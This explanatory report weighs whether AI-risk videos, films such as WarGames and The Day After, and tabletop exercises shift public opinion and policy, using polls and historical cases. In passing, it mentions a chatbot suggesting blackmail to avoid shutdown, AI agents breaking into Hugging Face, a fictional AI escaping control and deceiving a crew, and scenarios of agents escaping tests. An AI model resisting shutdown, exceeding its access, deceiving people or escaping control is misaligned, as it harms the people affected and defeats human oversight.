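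Advocacy groups can reach far more people by paying established creators. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on ControlAI's own channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and the sponsored episode of *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through its digital media programme and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

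A large view count may reflect a video's packaging more than its content. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel *Species*, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, so Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. It went on to get 10 million views.

Adding up the views of different videos would also count many people several times, because the same enthusiasts tend to subscribe to all the AI safety channels. Some views come from outside the United States. The 80,000 Hours video would have reached only about 3% of American adults even if every view had come from a different one.

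### What Americans said in 2026

The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction, and counts them as aware if they include AI, robots or computers. The share counted as aware rose from 7% in the first survey to 12% in the second, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the group's 2026 report.

The nine-point rise since 2024 is probably real, because with 300 people in each survey the margin of error on the change is about six points. The 24% level is less certain, because the respondents answer online surveys for money and may hear more about AI than most people. The group calls its method rough, notes that some participants do not take the questions seriously, and does not think the 24% means much on its own. The survey question also does not count people who expect AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure but not the end of humanity.

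Figures are much higher in polls that name the danger. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that in October 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

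| Question | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which three events are most likely to cause human extinction? | Awareness | 24% mention AI |
| How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | Concern | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at the right pace? | Opinion of the pace | 64% too fast |
| Which possible harms from AI worry you most? | Priority among AI risks | Extinction ranked last |

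The table paraphrases the questions. The last result comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the foundation found that the public ranked the danger to human existence below job losses and damage to human relationships. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues' messages about extinction came last.

The gap between 24% and 73% mostly reflects the difference between awareness and concern. Neither figure measures salience, such as how many of the 73% concerned about extinction would change their vote because of it. The Seismic Foundation's ranking comes closer, but it compares AI risks only with each other. None of the four questions mentions attacks on infrastructure.

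### Why films can't take the credit

The 80,000 Hours video could account for only a small part of the rise in awareness, unless its viewers went on to convince a great many others. Awareness rose by 17 points over a period that overlaps with the videos, but eight of those points came before April 2024, a year before *AI 2027* came out. If the remaining nine points held for the whole country, they would amount to about 24 million adults. That is almost three times the video's total views, which include repeat views and views from other countries.

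Much else changed in those years. Millions of people began to use chatbots at work and at home, and could see what AI could do without watching a film. Many came to fear for their jobs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls followed within three months. A respondent who was worried about AI that autumn could have been thinking of the break-in, a redundancy at work, a video or all three. Like the scandal that overtook Howell's study, such events can change opinion far more than a film can. They can raise or lower concern, since someone who finds a chatbot mostly helpful may become less worried.

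Public concern may also lead people to make and watch these films. People who are already uneasy about AI are more likely to click on a video about it, and creators choose subjects that attract clicks. 80,000 Hours thinks *AI 2027* does well almost regardless of who makes the video, and the versions by the BBC and Looking Glass Universe also did unusually well for their makers. The rising view counts could therefore partly result from public concern, as the broadcast of *The Day After* may have.

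Subtracting the change among non-viewers from the change among viewers would help isolate the film's effect, but less than in an experiment. Viewers might have been paying more attention to AI news anyway, which would make the effect look too large. If the film was as widely discussed as *The Day After*, it might also have changed the minds of people who never saw it, making its effect look too small.

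Researchers could avoid both problems by choosing at random where a film is advertised. A campaign group planning to advertise a new video in 40 American cities could start with 20 chosen by lottery, and survey people in all 40 before the advertisements and again three months later. News of a break-in would reach every city, but the advertisements and most of the local conversation about the video would reach only half. The survey should ask people to name threats to the country without a list, then to rank AI among the issues they care about, and only then to say how worried they are about an AI-enabled attack on the power supply, because naming that danger earlier would influence their other answers.

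## Whether films and exercises move policymakers

A film could change policy without changing public opinion if it reached a policymaker. Researchers can't randomly assign presidents to watch films, so the evidence consists of a few historical cases, which people tend to remember because a decision followed. Ronald Reagan, for example, watched several hundred films at Camp David as president, but people cite only the ones that preceded a decision.

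A film or a rehearsed crisis could lead senior officials to discuss a question they had been ignoring, speed up a decision their staff were already preparing, or change the content of a decision, for example by adding a rule nobody had proposed. The first effect is the easiest to document, because a witness can report that an official raised the subject after watching. To show that a film sped up a decision, a historian has to estimate when officials would otherwise have made it. To show that a film changed the content, the historian has to find something in the final text that came from the film and not from earlier drafts.

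| Film | Who saw it | Decision people credit to it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Reagan, June 1983 | Directive on computer security, September 1984 | 15 months |
| *The Day After* | Reagan, October 1983 | Treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles, December 1987 | Over four years |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* | Joe Biden, 2023 | Executive order on AI, October 2023 | Under four months |
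| *Slaughterbots* | Diplomats in Geneva, November 2017 | Treaty on autonomous weapons | No treaty in force after nine years |

### Reagan and *WarGames*

Reagan watched *WarGames* on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. In the film, a young hacker uses a modem to dial one telephone number after another until he reaches a military computer. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) used interviews and documents from the Reagan Library to reconstruct what followed the screening.

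The next Wednesday, Reagan met national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his index cards, described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey answered a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, on the security of government communications and computers.

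Reagan raised the subject in front of witnesses, at a meeting about something else, and named the film as the reason, which is good evidence that the film affected the agenda. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, no president or White House directive had previously discussed what people later called cyber warfare.

Vessey could answer so quickly because others in the government had worried about the problem for years. He had passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew the NSA had long been getting into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and reasoned that those countries could one day do the same to the United States. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had published a warning in 1967 about networked computers.

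The government had also begun to act. Aftergood (2012), in *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications*, describes an order from President Gerald Ford's administration about Soviet interception of private companies' communications. President Jimmy Carter followed with a directive on protecting telecommunications. Reagan's directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), replaced Carter's and continued the work begun under it. BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* calls Reagan's the first presidential directive on cybersecurity. That is fair if "cybersecurity" covers only computers, but the directive extended an existing policy.

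The NSA's internal history, *American Cryptology Book IV*, explains the directive without mentioning the film. In this account, the Carter administration had argued over which department should control communications security, and the NSA's director stalled, hoping Reagan's team would make a better decision. A group of White House security staff led by Kenneth deGraffenreid then pushed to give the NSA control. The agency had already set up a computer security centre in January 1981.

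The NSA's account also has problems. It lists the exposure of the Walker spy ring among the pressures that led to the directive, but the FBI arrested John Walker in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed it. An agency writing the history of its own rise may also leave out a film's influence on the president. Still, the two accounts are compatible. DeGraffenreid's group wanted a directive, and a president who kept asking about hackers would have made it easier to get one. The film may therefore have sped up the decision, although 15 months is not especially fast and nobody knows how long it would have taken without the film.

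There is little sign that the film affected the directive's content. The film's hacker is a teenager looking for computer games, while the White House named foreign governments, terrorists and criminals as the threats. A few paragraphs of the directive remain secret, but much of the rest sets up committees and divides responsibilities among departments. The most disputed provision gave the NSA a leading role in protecting computers outside the intelligence community, a role deGraffenreid's group had wanted it to have anyway. Congress took most of that role away in 1987. Kaplan writes that senior politicians then largely forgot the subject until real intrusions occurred during Bill Clinton's presidency.

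In Congress, it is even harder to separate the film's influence from that of real events. The House Subcommittee on Civil and Constitutional Rights held a hearing on a computer-crime bill nine months before *WarGames* came out, recorded in *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982). BGR reports that legislators later watched clips of the film at hearings. But *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos National Laboratory, shows that the 1983 hearings also dealt with the Milwaukee 414s, a group of young hackers who had broken into real computers. House members introduced six computer-crime bills in that session.

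Unlike most disaster films, *WarGames* was based on a premise that an expert had confirmed. Its writers weren't sure that a military computer would be open to ordinary telephone lines, so they asked Ware, who had helped design the software for the real one. He told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. The film brought Reagan an expert's warning that had circulated for 16 years without reaching a president, and Vessey could check it within a week. If Vessey had reported that the plot was impossible, Reagan would probably have lost interest.

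### Reagan and *The Day After*

Reagan saw *The Day After* on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before ABC broadcast it. Far Out's *The TV movie that changed the course of the Cold War* connects the film to the treaty that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed four years later. By 1991, the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles under that treaty. Nicholas Meyer, who directed the film, has said it may have helped prevent a nuclear war.

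Reagan's diary supports this story less than its popularity suggests. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, Reagan called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Deterrence was already his policy. Gizmodo takes the entry as a sign that the film confirmed his views. Lawson writes that Reagan claimed in the diary that the film had helped change his views, but Reagan made no such claim in that day's entry.

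Two days before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, Reagan described it as "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" by presenting it as a reason to continue existing policy. Secretary of State George Shultz was to appear on ABC immediately afterwards. This public relations plan is the film's best-documented effect on the government.

Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, argues more carefully that the film mattered. By early 1984 Reagan's speeches about the Soviet Union had become much more conciliatory, and Craig attributes the change to the events of autumn 1983, including the film. Those events also included the Soviet destruction of a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, and a NATO exercise that, in Craig's account, led the Soviet Union to put its forces on a war footing. With so many events in three months, historians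 can't isolate the effect of Reagan watching the film at Camp David.

Craig also gives weight to a briefing on American plans for nuclear war, which Reagan later compared with the film. The comparison is good evidence that the film stayed in his mind, but the briefing was not a response to it. Reagan noted that the Joint Chiefs had spent two years preparing the briefing, which he had requested in October 1981. In the same entry he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should reassure them, and that he and Shultz had discussed new ways of communicating with Moscow. The film could have made him more receptive to that idea, though he didn't mention it as a reason.

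Nuclear war was already near the top of Reagan's agenda, so the film can't have put it there. He had proposed scrapping the same class of missiles in November 1981, two years before he saw the film, so the content of the treaty didn't come from the film either. The United States began deploying new missiles of that class in Europe within days of the broadcast. The treaty also needed a Soviet leader willing to accept it, and Gorbachev did not take power until 1985. The film may have had a modest effect on timing, but we can't measure that from the diary.

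### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff. The film's villain is the Entity, an AI that has escaped its makers' control. Near the start, it tricks the crew of a Russian submarine into sinking their own vessel. When Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, Reed told the Associated Press that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

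Many retellings of the anecdote leave out Reed's "if", although he was describing a president who was already concerned about AI. Biden had met the heads of leading AI companies that May, and his cabinet and scientific advisers had discussed the subject several times. Reed said Biden had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

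The dates also make it unlikely that the film prompted the executive order. It opened in the United States on 12 July 2023. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Even if Biden saw the film on its first weekend, his staff would have had only about five days to start developing an order in response.

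Some of the order's content does resemble the film's plot. The order required companies to tell the government about the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. Its definition of a dangerous model included those that could evade human control through deception or enable powerful cyberattacks, and it told federal agencies to assess how AI might endanger critical infrastructure. But researchers had been warning about all of these dangers for years. The order also dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and visas for foreign experts, which are not part of the plot.

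The film may have made Biden more eager to finish an executive order that was already being prepared. Even that is a guess, because the only evidence is a remark by an aide who was promoting the order at the time. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### *Slaughterbots* and the talks in Geneva

The makers of *Slaughterbots* aimed it at a United Nations group of government experts on autonomous weapons. The campaign page *The urgent fight to stop Slaughterbots* gives the film's release date as 13 November 2017, the day the group began its first formal meeting. Campaigners showed the film at these talks in Geneva.

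Governments had been discussing the weapons informally since 2014 and had agreed in 2016 to set up the expert group, so the film did not put the subject on their agenda. According to Common Dreams, the meeting ended with a call for further discussion, which disappointed the campaigners. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined the campaign's list of countries wanting a ban, bringing it to 22. But diplomats usually come to such meetings with instructions from home, and few governments change their position on a treaty within five days of a video's release.

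Support has grown a great deal since then. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for more talks on the subject, and three, including Russia, voted against. According to the campaign page, most UN members now support a binding treaty that would ban the most unpredictable weapons and regulate the rest. The film may have helped by giving campaigners a memorable example. But over the same years, drones transformed the war in Ukraine, which gave governments a real example of what they could do.

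The expert group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Its members gave themselves until a review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement, and left open whether it would be binding. As of December 2026, no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. A few military powers could have prevented a treaty even if *Slaughterbots* had convinced nearly every diplomat who saw it, whereas Reagan and Biden could each sign an order alone.

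### Exercises for officials

Officials also encounter imagined attacks in tabletop exercises, where they or their staff talk through how they would respond to an invented crisis. The organisers decide what they want to test, write a scenario and give each player a role, often the player's real job. A facilitator describes the opening situation and then introduces new information at intervals, such as a news bulletin or a call from a power company. Each time, the players have to agree on what to do. Afterwards the organisers write up what went wrong, for example that two agencies each thought the other was in charge.

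RAND developed one of the best-known methods in the early 1990s, and Lawson traces its name, "The Day After", to the success of the film. It has three steps:

1. The players act as presidential advisers in a crisis set a few years in the future, and recommend a response.
2. The story moves forward to a point at which the crisis has become much worse, and they have to advise again.
3. They return to the present and decide what the government should do now to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

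At each step of RAND's exercise, the group works against the clock on a memo to the president. The most important difference from a film is that the exercise returns players to the present, where they have to propose a measure and defend it to colleagues who may think it illegal or too expensive. Viewers of *American Blackout* only watch the country fall apart. In terms of fear-appeal theory, the exercise presents a threat together with a chance to do something about it, and its players have the power to act.

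Exercises, like films, have the weakness that the attack always happens. Suppose a rehearsal shows that a better emergency plan would reduce the damage from a blackout by $2 billion. If such a blackout has a 1% chance of happening each year, the plan is worth about $20 million a year. If the chance is 0.01%, it is worth $200,000. The exercise can help estimate the $2 billion but not the probability, which players may well overestimate after spending a day in a simulated crisis.

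In 1995, RAND ran its cyberattack exercises with senior officials and company executives. The following year, President Clinton set up a commission on protecting the country's infrastructure. The exercises may have made officials more receptive, but the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 had already led the government to review what else attackers might target.

### Eligible Receiver

The clearest case of an exercise changing policy is Eligible Receiver, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff held in June 1997 without warning most of the people whose networks it tested. A team from the NSA played hackers working for North Korea. Within days, they used publicly available equipment and software to break into important military networks, including those of Pacific Command. Few defenders noticed the break-ins, and some who did had nobody to report them to.

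The break-ins proved that the military's networks were vulnerable, but the hackers only simulated their attacks on civilian infrastructure. The prediction that those attacks would have cut off electricity and emergency telephone lines in several cities rested on the planners' judgment, much as a film's plot rests on its writers' judgment.

Eligible Receiver also showed that no single organisation was responsible for defending the military's computers. In December 1998 the Pentagon created one, the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense. The remedy matches the gap so closely that this is better evidence of an effect on the content of policy than any of the films provides. It isn't conclusive, because a real attack exposed the same gap. In February 1998 two Californian teenagers and an Israeli accomplice broke into Defense Department computers, and officials at first suspected Iraq.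 That intrusion may have been what finally persuaded the Pentagon to close the gap.

### Cyber ShockWave

On 16 February 2010 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, held an exercise called Cyber ShockWave in front of an audience, and CNN broadcast it that weekend. Former senior officials played the president's advisers, including former homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff as national security adviser. In the scenario, a malicious program spreads through a basketball app on people's smartphones and overloads the telephone networks. Later the power fails across much of the eastern United States.

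The players responded to scripted news bulletins in their own words. They argued over whether the president had the legal power to make telephone companies disconnect infected phones, and whether an attack routed through computers in Russia justified any action against Russia. A film about the same attack could easily skip the question of the president's legal power by having the president give the order. That question may be the most useful part of the exercise for a legislator, because a new law could settle it.

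The format also had drawbacks. The players no longer held office, so they could not act on what they learned, and people who know they are on television may avoid admitting confusion. Viewers at home watched them struggle but could not take part, much like viewers of *American Blackout*. Cybersecurity was already a White House priority, and no major law can be traced to the exercise.

In a later demonstration, in March 2012, the Obama administration showed senators a simulated cyberattack on New York City's electricity supply during a heatwave, while urging them to pass a cybersecurity bill. That August, 52 senators voted to move the bill forward, eight short of the 60 it needed. Many opponents accepted that the threat was serious but objected to new rules for private companies, a disagreement that the film-like simulation did not settle.

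### Rehearsals for an AI attack

Recent exercises have included AI-enabled attacks. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of the House of Representatives had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. Unlike the players in Cyber ShockWave, they were serving legislators who could introduce bills. However, a simulation with China as the attacker might lead them to spend more on defence or plan retaliation without making them more willing to regulate American AI companies.

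In the original Axios report of October 2026, Curi writes that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe. They considered catastrophes caused by a criminal misusing an available model and by a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's own tests. They assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down, but would be held back by divisions in their own party and an economy that depends heavily on AI investment.

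OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and that these are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the forecast of a major event within six to twelve months came from many industry insiders. It was not a finding of the exercises.

According to Curi, the preparation is mainly a race to educate members of Congress. Executives believed that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they expected an attack to put AI on the agenda and wanted to influence the laws that politicians would then turn to. This strategy makes sense if legislators in a crisis use whatever proposals are ready. Some competing proposals already exist, including a pause in the development of advanced AI, a ban on superintelligence, and a bipartisan bill that would require a way to switch advanced systems off.

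Lawson regards such exercises partly as marketing, but the companies also know things about their models that legislators need to learn. A briefing could be accurate about the danger and still favour remedies that suit the company giving it. If an attack occurs, researchers could look for the companies' influence by comparing the bills that follow with the companies' earlier briefings to Congress, but only if legislators had kept and published the briefing papers.
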